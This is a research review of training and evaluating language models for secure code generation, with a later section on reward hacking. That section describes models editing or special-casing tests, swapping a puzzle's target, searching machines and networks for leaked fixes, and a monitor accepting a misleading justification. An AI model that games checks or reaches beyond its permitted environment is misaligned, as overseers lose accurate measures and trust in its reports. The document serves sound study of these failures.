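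Farinha tested an approach between a general reminder and a list of the tested weaknesses. His software uses the task description to select requirements from a security manual, without access to the tests, and gives them to the agent before it writes code. On 59 DualGauge tasks, the share of programs that passed all the security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The number of programs that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, an increase that could be due to chance.

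On 28 BaxBench applications, the share of working programs that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. However, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Six applications worked without the requirements but failed with them. Two contained ordinary coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed for. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registers a user with the password `pass1`. Farinha calls this a fault in the tests, which seems right for that password. When he replaced such values in a related set of runs, the results with the requirements were better than those without them for one framework (20 to 17) and equal for the other. However, he chose the replacements after seeing the results, and he built the software he was testing.

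### Whether the test is fair

Farinha points out that a model may score low because it cannot write the secure version or because it did not infer that the task called for one. If a benchmark never mentions security, its scores cannot be used to distinguish these causes, and it seems harsh to fail a model for an unstated requirement. OpenAI's engineers treated tests that required a function name not given in the task as a defect in SWE-bench Verified.

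However, a function name is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer it, whereas it can infer that nobody wants an uploaded archive to overwrite the server's own program. To account for this difference, Zhao and colleagues had an agent check that the request stated or reasonably implied every part of the secure solution, and reviewers rewrote security tests that depended on one particular implementation.

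The objection is stronger where the right behaviour depends on how people will use the program. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent must define the settings for signing a report, including a password. The specification says that this group of settings appears when the program prints its configuration, and the neighbouring code prints every setting it has. All six agents followed that convention, so the password appeared in reports that users publish. A good programmer might have asked about this, but Wu and colleagues had disabled the agents' ability to ask questions.

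However, users can rarely state the requirement, because they would first have to know about the attack. Even the programmers of these projects had missed the flaws that the tasks are based on. If the request has to mention every danger, most users will get vulnerable code, regardless of who is to blame.

The runs with a security reminder give a rough idea of how much of the problem comes from agents overlooking security. The reminder cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that worked but were vulnerable from 64.4% to 41.4%, a reduction of about a third. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the reduction was less than a tenth. Lack of skill does not explain all the remaining cases, because the reminder is a general sentence that does not tell the agent which data to withhold.

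When choosing an agent for users who never mention security, the relevant score is the one without a security reminder, while the score with a reminder better measures what the model can do. The company that supplies the agent can also put the reminder in its standing instructions so that users don't have to think of it, and projects such as SecureVibe and SecCoderX try to train the model to write secure code without being reminded.

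## Training models to write secure code

Several projects have tried to train models to write secure code without a reminder in the prompt, using examples, preference pairs and rewards. They all face the difficulty that a model can produce fewer vulnerabilities by writing less code that works.

### Supervised training on repaired code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds security examples to instruction tuning. Each example has a request and two programs that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. In one example, the request is for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program creates a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum, and the vulnerable one creates a 1,024-bit key.

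The rest of the two programs is identical, so a loss over every token would mostly train the model on code unrelated to security. SafeCoder therefore compares the two texts and sets a mask m to 1 for the tokens that differ and 0 for all others. For the secure program, training lowers the ordinary loss on the marked tokens:

L_secure = −Σ mₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For the vulnerable program, it lowers an *unlikelihood loss*, which is large when the model gives the marked tokens a high probability:

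L_vulnerable = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Suppose `2048` and `1024` are single tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both losses are then 2.3. If training swaps the probabilities, both losses fall to 0.1.

The second loss has no effect when the flaw is a missing check. The safe version of `unpack` has extra lines, but the unsafe version has no tokens that the safe one lacks, so its mask is all zeros. The model can learn only from the first loss, which makes the check more likely.

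To find real pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, He and colleagues searched 145 million commits. Filtering by keyword and size left about 150,000, of which CodeQL could analyse 25,000. It confirmed 1,211 security fixes, which rebalancing and cleaning reduced to 465 examples. Adding an older hand-checked set brought the total to 1,268 examples covering 25 types of weakness. The models are trained on these examples mixed with a much larger set of ordinary instruction data.

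On 60 short coding scenarios, Code Llama with 7 billion parameters wrote secure code 66.6% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 91.2% of the time with SafeCoder. SafeCoder lowered its HumanEval score only slightly, from 36.8% to 35.9%. Both the masks and the unlikelihood loss helped. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 92.1% of the time with the full method, 79.9% without the masks and 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss.

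However, He et al. used CodeQL both to select the new training pairs and to evaluate the results. They also measured security and functional correctness on different problems, so these figures do not show how many of the secure programs worked.

### Examples written from the CWE catalogue

Because real security fixes are rare, *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two data sets from the CWE catalogue's descriptions of 44 weaknesses. For the first, the models wrote 1,560 programs meant to be vulnerable, but two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, confirmed only 475. The models then proposed five repairs for each of these, and further checks left 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. The second set consists of 15,600 programs in which neither analyser found a fault, without vulnerable counterparts. Generating the secure programs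 cost about $224.

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on CWEval, which runs functional and security tests on the same 119 tasks. These are the joint pass rates:

| Training | Code Llama 7B | Mistral 7B | CodeGen2 7B | StarCoder 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 8.9% | 12.5% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeCoder | 7.1% | 11.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 22.9% | 17.9% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
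| Secure-Instruct, secure programs only | 22.9% | 18.3% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

SafeCoder's version of Code Llama wrote secure code over 90% of the time in SafeCoder's own evaluation, but here it scored below Code Llama without any of this training. Secure-Instruct more than doubled Code Llama's score but made little difference to CodeGen2 and StarCoder. Training on the pairs also lowered CodeGen2's HumanEval score from 15.3% to 8.1%.

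The vulnerable examples may not have been necessary. When Li and colleagues cut the secure-only set to about the size of the paired one, training on either set gave similar results on a separate benchmark scored by CodeQL. This seems to conflict with SafeCoder's gain from its unlikelihood loss, but the secure-only set also covers more types of weakness, which may have made up for the lack of negative examples.

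### Preference pairs from the model's own mistakes

Both of these methods train a model on other people's or other models' code, which may not contain the mistakes it makes itself. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, therefore build preference pairs from the model's own output:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrites ordinary requests so that a natural answer is likely to contain a particular weakness. For example, a flaw in how web pages display user input can only appear if the request involves a web page.
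2. The model in training answers, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable programs.
3. The same model repairs each program after being told what the analyser found. The analyser checks the repair.
4. The repaired program becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

The third step relies on the model being able to fix many flaws that it does not avoid without being asked. Only about 0.7% of ordinary requests triggered vulnerable code, and the rewritten requests triggered 25 times as much of it.

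Training on these pairs alone can teach a model to add protections everywhere. If many repairs clean up text before showing it on a web page, the model may start writing programs that do the same to text printed on a command line, which would corrupt the output. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add pairs with ordinary requests, where the ordinary program is preferred over the one with the repair. They train with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

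The number of ordinary pairs matters a great deal. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the share of them included in training:

| Ordinary pairs included | Vulnerable programs | Ordinary problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 45.1% |

In a related comparison, the figures for the model before this training were 40.8% and 42.8%. When trained on few ordinary pairs, the model wrote hardly any detectable vulnerabilities but lost almost two thirds of its ability to solve ordinary problems.

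In the main experiment, the share of vulnerable programs from Code Llama 7B fell from 52.0% to 26.0%, compared with 40.3% when Xu and colleagues used SafeCoder's data instead. Scores on ordinary problems rose slightly.

In another experiment, a small model without further training revised its code whenever the analyser flagged a problem. With up to five revisions, 26.3% of programs were still vulnerable, close to the 25.0% for ProSec. With up to ten, the share fell to 19.4%. The revisions take extra time on every request, but they are an option for developers who cannot train the model.

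### Training on the tokens that differ

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) combines preference pairs with masks like SafeCoder's. The method is called localized preference optimization. It compares the secure program y⁺ and the insecure program y⁻ only on the tokens where they differ, which the masks m⁺ and m⁻ mark:

Δ = (β / n⁺) · Σ m⁺ₜ · log π(y⁺ₜ) − (β / n⁻) · Σ m⁻ₜ · log π(y⁻ₜ)

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σ (1 − m⁺ₜ) · log π(y⁺ₜ)

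Each probability depends on the request and the earlier tokens, which the formula omits for brevity. The lengths of the two programs are n⁺ and n⁻, and γ is the margin by which the secure program's score should exceed the insecure one's. The last term is the ordinary supervised loss on the rest of the secure answer, included to keep the model writing sensible code around the security check.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, 9,987 pairs of Python programs covering 431 types of weakness, with explanations of the flaws and repairs. Static analysers found faults in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, and one round of revision cut this to 12.7%. Three rounds cut it to 9.4% but made the programs needlessly complicated, and a model trained on them was slightly worse at both security and ordinary problems.

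The training has two stages. The model first learns to write an explanation of the likely flaw followed by secure code, and then trains on the preference pairs. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method for StarCoder2 7B:

| Training | Programs with a detected flaw | HumanEval-X pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
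| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the supervised term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Without the masks, the preference stage gives no improvement over supervised training. Removing the supervised term results in the fewest detected flaws, but the model solves far fewer problems. According to *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, training without this term can push a model towards incoherent code, in which an analyser finds no flaws.

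The full method does not always avoid this trade-off. For Mistral 7B, the share of programs with a detected flaw fell from 27.4% after the supervised stage to 14.7%, but the model's pass@1 on ordinary problems fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. The evaluation relies on CodeQL and Bandit, the two analysers that helped to revise the training data, rather than on attacks.

### Rewards for security as well as tests

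Reinforcement learning can reward the same program for both security and function. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* describes REAL, which combines feedback from program analysis with checks that the code works. REAL does not need human-written reference solutions. This kind of reward could score the safe `unpack` higher than the unsafe one if the analysis detects path traversal. REAL's developers want to add more comprehensive detectors because the model cannot learn from flaws that the analysis misses.

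A pilot project shows how a security reward can end up having no effect. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters using this reward:

R = 0.6 × R_function + 0.4 × R_security

The functional part gives partial credit for valid syntax, for running without errors and for printing something, and more for each test passed. The security part starts at 1 and falls when Bandit, an analyser for Python, reports a fault. Sijwali and Saha evaluated four versions of the model on 20 contest problems each, and Bandit reported no faults in any of the 80 programs. The security part was therefore always 1, even though one version wrote valid Python for only three of the 20 problems.

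If the programs written during training were equally free of security flaws, the security part of the reward cancelled out of the advantage and the model learned nothing from it. Contest programs usually read numbers and print an answer, so they offer few chances to mishandle a file or a password.

### SecCoderX and its vulnerability model

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents SecCoderX, a method that trains models on tasks that invite security flaws. The tasks were built from collections of vulnerable code that researchers had assembled to train detectors. For each piece of code, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested projects in which it might occur, then wrote requests that could lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 requests covering 24 types of weakness.

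The security judge is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained to reason about whether a program contains a given weakness. Wu and colleagues chose a model because static analysers were slower, missed more types of weakness and often needed complete programs that compile. On four detection benchmarks, the judge found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct, so it can penalise a good deal of secure code.

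There were no functional tests for the 24,000 requests. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with the one the model wrote before security training, on the assumption that similar code will do the same job. The reward is:

r = r_format + r_security + r_length + r_security × r_length × (1 + r_structure)

- r_format is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked block, and otherwise 0.
- r_security is 2 if the vulnerability model judges the code secure, and otherwise 0.
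- r_length is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- r_structure, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, ignoring the names of variables.

Here are some invented cases, all with correct formatting:

| New program | r_security | r_length | r_structure | Reward |
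|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and vulnerable | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Secure, with a small addition | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure, with a very different structure | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Secure, but 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3.0 |

The product prevents the model from earning a high reward by deleting the risky feature, but it can also penalize a good repair to a short function. The unsafe `unpack` has five lines. A path check that adds two lines makes it 40% longer and could earn 7.6. One that adds three lines makes it 60% longer and, with r_structure still at 0.8, would earn 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2, which is below the 2.0 for leaving the function unsafe. Most programs are longer than this, so such cases may be uncommon.

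### Whether SecCoderX preserves function

Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on CWEval and on CyberSecEval, a benchmark of requests that tend to produce insecure code. Their combined score gives each secure program its functional score, from 0 to 1, and each insecure program 0, then takes the average. Unlike the joint pass rate, it gives credit to secure programs that only partly work. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over both benchmarks, were:

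| Training | Secure | Functional score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 47.57% | 57.25% | 32.45% |
| SafeCoder | 43.71% | 40.35% | 20.15% |
| ProSec | 48.30% | 37.15% | 20.53% |
| SecCoderX | 54.03% | 56.31% | 35.82% |

SecCoderX raised the combined score by 3.37 points. Its functional score fell slightly, so the gain came from security. SafeCoder and ProSec both did much worse than the model they started from.

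The size of the gain depends on how a benchmark checks whether code works. On CWEval, which runs tests, the combined score rose by only 1.4 points, from 32.91% to 34.31%, and for Code Llama 7B it fell slightly, from 18.96% to 18.07%. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each program and grade its function from 0 to 5. The combined score on that benchmark rose by 5.3 points. Most of the average gain therefore depends on Gemini's grades.

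Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the security term lowered the combined score by 2.61 points, and removing the length term lowered it by 2.30. Removing the structure term, which compares code structure, raised the combined score by 0.54 points, even though the functional score fell by 5.55. This can happen because the combined score doesn't measure whether insecure programs work, so a loss of function in those programs does not lower it. The 0.54-point rise could also be due to chance. The structure term seems to preserve function, but on this evidence it does not produce more code that is both secure and useful.

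### Why the results for ProSec and SafeCoder disagree

Xu and colleagues reported that ProSec did not reduce functional correctness, while Wu and colleagues found a large loss. Both could be right, because Xu and colleagues tested only ordinary programming problems. When Wu and colleagues tested a ProSec version of Code Llama on HumanEval+, it also kept its pass@1 of 26.0%. But on CWEval, whose tasks involve security, its functional score fell from 42.5% to 27.4%. Security training may reduce functional correctness most on tasks where security matters, which tests on ordinary problems would miss. Wu and colleagues trained the ProSec version of the Qwen model in the table themselves, so that result also depends on how well they reproduced the method.

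SafeCoder's poor result may instead come from the general instruction data from 2023 that it mixes with its security examples. Training on this mix raised Code Llama's HumanEval+ score from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered the newer Qwen model's score from 79.9% to 62.1%. Qwen had already received better instruction tuning, so the older general data probably accounts for some of the loss.

### Training agents to plan and test for attacks

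These methods train models to write a single program in one answer, whereas Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, train agents that work in repositories. They first examined 166 working solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for SusVibes. Solutions were more likely to pass the benchmark's security tests when the agent had planned for the specific weakness in the task (correlation 0.29), coded against it (0.47) or tested for it (0.20). When the researchers counted the agent's security testing of any kind, the correlation was −0.19. Testing for the wrong attack evidently does not help, though the negative correlation may also arise because agents test more on harder tasks.

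They then created training examples of four kinds:

- **Ordinary coding:** the agent gets a request that does not name the weakness.
- **Security-focused coding:** the request names the weakness to avoid.
- **Planning:** the agent reads a request and identifies the weaknesses that its implementation could have.
- **Testing:** the agent writes a test that the secure version passes and the vulnerable version fails.

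Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples generated by MiniMax M2.7, a larger open model. They kept only successful examples, which for coding tasks meant that the code passed both functional and security tests. Only 205 of the examples are planning or testing tasks, but these seem valuable, because fine-tuning on a set of similar size with only coding examples gave worse results.

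Reinforcement learning comes next. A rollout gets 1 if it passes both kinds of test, 0.5 if it passes only the functional ones, and −0.5 if its code fails both. Missing or unusable patches get less. Suppose eight rollouts have these results:

| Result | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both kinds of test | 3 | −0.5 | −1.24 |
| Works but is insecure | 4 | 0.5 | +0.56 |
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | +1.46 |

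The mean reward is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.556. Training reinforces the secure solution most, but it also reinforces the insecure ones. With these three rewards, insecure working code gets a negative advantage only when there are more than twice as many secure rollouts as failed ones. Early in training, the model therefore mainly learns to write code that works. If the reward were 0 for everything except fully secure solutions, insecure code would get an advantage of −0.38 in this example, but a group without a secure rollout would provide no training signal.

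### Learning from hints

A reward for secure rollouts has no effect if the model never writes one. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model also learns from a copy of itself that has been given hints. The method has three steps:

1. The model attempts the task with the ordinary request.
2. The copy reads the same attempt along with hints about the vulnerability, and the software records which next token it would favour at each point.
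3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

For `unpack`, the hint could be that the function must reject the file name `../../app/settings.py`. After the line that computes the target path, the copy might give `if` a probability of 0.8, while the model gives it 0.2. Training would then make `if` more likely, even if every rollout in the group left out the check.

The hints need to be specific. Wang and colleagues found that hints naming the type of weakness barely helped, while hints with concrete attack inputs helped more. They wrote the training hints with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had access to the security tests. The trained model does not get these hints when people use it.

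The next table compares the stages on AutoBaxBench, a set of web server tasks similar to BaxBench, and PatchEval-Gen, which asks for features in real repositories:

| Training | AutoBaxBench functional | AutoBaxBench joint | PatchEval-Gen functional | PatchEval-Gen joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Coding examples only | 43.4% | 24.1% | 54.7% | 10.0% |
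| All four kinds of example | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| Four kinds, then rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Four kinds, then rewards and hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

Most of the gain on AutoBaxBench came from the supervised examples. No version gained more than two points in the joint pass rate on PatchEval-Gen, which has 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues call these tasks held out, but their appendix lists the same numbers of tasks, 420 and 100, for the last stage of training. The scores in the last two rows may therefore come from tasks the models had trained on.

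The results on other benchmarks are better evidence. The best joint pass rate on BaxBench was 6.9 points above the original model's, and the best functional pass rate on SusVibes rose by 13.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which does not test security, the share of solved tasks rose from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%. Unlike SafeCoder and ProSec in the tests by Wu and colleagues, SecureVibe improved function as well as security. One likely reason is that its coding examples had to pass both functional and security tests.

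### Weaknesses that were not in the training data

A developer cannot collect examples of every type of vulnerability, so it matters whether training on some types helps with others. SafeCoder showed little sign of this. On types absent from its training data, the share of secure programs rose from 49.3% to 50.4% for Code Llama and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B. Mistral was the exception, with an increase from 57.7% to 67.4%.

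Localized preference optimization did much better. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* removed every weakness type found in two benchmarks from its training data and trained StarCoder2 again on the rest. On one benchmark, 16.6% of the resulting programs had a detected flaw, compared with 56.3% for the original model and 11.4% for the model trained on the full data. The full data covered 431 weakness types, so closely related ones probably remained after the removal. For instance, a check that keeps file access inside a folder can prevent several separately numbered weaknesses.

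SecureVibe's results on tasks with new types come from functional and security tests rather than analysers. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Training | SusVibes: working | SusVibes: working and secure | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 16 of 78 | 6 of 78 | 44 of 140 | 15 of 140 |
| All four kinds of example | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
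| Four kinds, then rewards | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Four kinds, then rewards and hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

Every trained version produced a larger number of secure solutions than the original model, but much of the increase came from writing more code that works. On BaxBench, the version with hints wrote 12 more working programs than the original, but the share of working programs that were secure stayed at 34%. The version with rewards alone raised that share to 45%. On SusVibes, the version with hints raised it from 38% to 50%, but the 50% is based on only 30 working solutions. Some of the weakness types counted as new also resemble types in the training data. For example, Wang and colleagues consider unsafe file uploads, a new type in BaxBench, similar to path traversal, which the training data included.

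## Reward hacking in coding tasks and what reduces it

Adding security tests to the reward, as SecureVibe does, brings the reward closer to what the developer wants but does not rule out reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task.

### How training reinforces a hack

A rollout's advantage depends only on the rewards, so the update reinforces a hack that passes the tests just as it would a real solution. Suppose eight rollouts attempt `second_largest`. One writes the function correctly, one makes the tests accept anything, and six fail. The solution and the hack both get an advantage of +1.73.

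On a single problem, training favours a hack and a correct solution about equally. Over many problems, it can favour the hack more, because one trick may work on hundreds of problems that each need a different solution. Hacks gain most on hard problems. If 15 of 16 rollouts fail and the other is a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87 and is the only rollout in the group with a positive advantage.

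Training can only reinforce a hack that the model has tried. If the model hacks once in 10,000 rollouts, a training step with 1,024 rollouts has only about a 10% chance of containing a hack. If it hacks once in 100, each step contains about ten hacks on average. What the model learned before reinforcement learning can therefore strongly affect whether it learns to hack.

### Three ways to pass without solving the task

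Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results, which is much harder when the tests are hidden.

A model can also alter the tests, or the software that runs them, so that its code passes. Developers can keep the test files where the model cannot edit them and restore the originals before scoring. This may not be enough if the model's program runs together with the tests and can interfere with them.

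Even a perfect test suite may not detect that a model found an existing answer, because the patch may be correct. In a repository task, the programmers' own fix may be in the repository's history, in an installed copy of the project or online. A user who just wants the bug fixed might be glad that the agent found it, but rewarding this in training teaches the model to search for fixes instead of working them out.

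Passing weak tests with a wrong program is not necessarily hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) count it as an ordinary mistake when a function mishandles overlapping time intervals but passes because no visible test includes them.

Faulty tasks make the distinction harder. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, includes nine problems that each have several reasonable answers but whose tests accept only one. In some cases the accepted answer is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without special-casing or changing the tests. Hacking was much more common on these nine problems, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that the right behaviour on them is debatable.

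### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures reward hacking by creating conflicts between the tests and the request. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests in two ways for 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The one-off version changes one expected result, so a test might require the function to return 3 where the request implies 2. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it.

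The instructions tell the model to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a faulty test. A model that follows these instructions scores 0%, and any pass counts as a hack. For the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that neither the human patch nor an unchanged repository passed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. More capable models generally hacked more, though the newer Claude models hacked less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder hacked the conflicting repository tasks, they edited the tests over 79% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased the tests, changed how the program compares values, or made it return different results for the same input on successive calls.

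Some of these passes are less clear-cut than their scoring implies. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that was wrong and left a comment explaining why. This broke an explicit instruction, but a user might object less to it than to a function that secretly detects the tests. The rates also come from tasks that no honest attempt can pass, so they don't measure how often the models hack in normal use. However, training sets contain similar tasks because of accidental faults in the tests, and only a hack earns the reward on those tasks.

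### Instructions, access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions. These results are for the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of the loosest | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% → 1% |
| the same | o3, contest problems | over 85% → 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | GPT-5, repository tasks | 66% → 54% |
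| the same | Claude Opus 4.1, repository tasks | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, repository tasks | 54% → 9% |
| the same | o3, repository tasks | 49% → 12% |
| One submission instead of several | average of all models, repository tasks | 38% → 33% |

The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, though doing both was impossible in these tasks. Removing the requirement to pass the tests made little difference for GPT-5 and o3, whose reward hacking rates stayed above 85%. The strictest instructions told the model to stop when it found a faulty test and not to write code to fit that test.

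In repository tasks, giving GPT-5 and o3 a way to end the task reduced reward hacking far more than strict wording alone. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less. Without this option, the model received another failure message after every honest attempt.

Hiding the tests reduced hacking to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss but does not prevent special-casing. It helped especially with Claude Opus 4.1, which hacked mainly by editing tests.

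Detecting hacks afterwards was harder in large tasks. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of hacks on contest problems but only 42–65% on repository tasks. In one missed case, a model was asked to stop using an outdated setting, but it kept preferring that setting to satisfy the altered test and called this backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, though the model may have misunderstood the task.

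### When hacking decides the score

These models are from 2025, and newer ones still hack. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a software benchmark. MIRI, a research organisation that warns about the dangers of AI, chose its examples to show hacking, so they do not show how often models typically hack.

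METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that hacking made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to score. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post that reported this. R&D World gives the resulting estimates:

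| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

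### Looking for an existing fix

To look for a different kind of hack on SWE-bench Pro, Cursor had a model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judge whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. When Cursor restricted access to the repository's history and the web, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Much of that drop probably came from no longer being able to retrieve fixes, though some could come from losing legitimate documentation.

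Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models search for an existing answer even when none is available. He chose 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler LLVM, and ran nine models three times on each. He blocked the network, removed later changes from the repository's history and made the environment read-only, so the model could study the code and propose a fix but not edit or test it.

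Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks. Gui divides the searches into three levels of severity: looking for later versions of the project, examining data that version control no longer displays, and searching the rest of the machine. The table covers nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It excludes one build failure because looking through installed packages is a normal part of that task. A task counts if Gui recorded a search in any of the three runs.

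| Model | Tasks with a recorded search |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 of 9 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 of 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 of 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 of 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 of 9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 of 9 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 9 |

Across all 20 tasks, Gui recorded only one search by Claude Opus 4.8, in the build failure. He concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the hacking that users reported earlier. Cursor's audit makes this doubtful. Gui cites it as showing that one frontier model had recovered the fix in most of its successes, and that model was Opus 4.8. The two setups differ in many ways, so a model that searches in one may not search in the other. Gui's study includes no models from OpenAI or Google.

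Gui also reports that models searched more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more hacking in ImpossibleBench on tasks whose original versions were easier. The difference may arise because Gui counts attempts, while ImpossibleBench counts only successful hacks, which require the model to understand the code well enough to pass the altered tests.

### Whether every search is a hack

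Gui tries not to count ordinary engineering. He allows, for example, listing a project's full history and reproducing a fix from memory. However, several of the searches he does count also look ordinary. In two of the 35 cases behind the table, the only recorded behaviour was listing installed source code, libraries or headers. Gui places this in the most severe category, but a programmer might do it to find out what the code can use.

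Programmers commonly look for an upstream fix before writing their own. The instructions Gui describes tell the model to reason and use its tools, and they don't rule out such a search. His distinction between memory and search is also debatable. By his definition, a model is working honestly if it remembers the published fix but hacking if it tries to download it, although in neither case does it work out the repair itself.

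The behavior in other records is harder to excuse. In one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was working on a Linux bug and reasoned that benchmarks often start from a copy of the whole repository, which might still contain the fix. It then looked for hidden changes, tried to access the network and searched the machine for another copy of the source. Whether or not this broke an instruction, the model was looking for a weakness in what it took to be a test.

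### Whether models learned to search in training

Gui argues that models acquired this habit from reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer. Such leaks do occur, and models from several companies used similar sequences of searches, which fits his explanation. But his study compares finished models and does not vary their training. The models could also have learned the habit from human programmers, from public discussions of leaks in SWE-bench, or from recorded sessions of other models. The read-only environment may also have encouraged searching, because the models could not test their own ideas.

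A direct test would be to train copies of one model in leaking and sealed environments, then compare how often they search elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues manipulated training to study a simpler hack than searching. Their task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model gets one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the expression, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can change either. The training reward depends on whether the check passes, while a separate program measures true success by comparing the expression with the original problem.

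For example, one problem gives the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and a target of 57. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model failed to find it and replaced the check with one that accepts anything. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small models directly with GRPO. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as in ordinary test-filtered fine-tuning. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, nearly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

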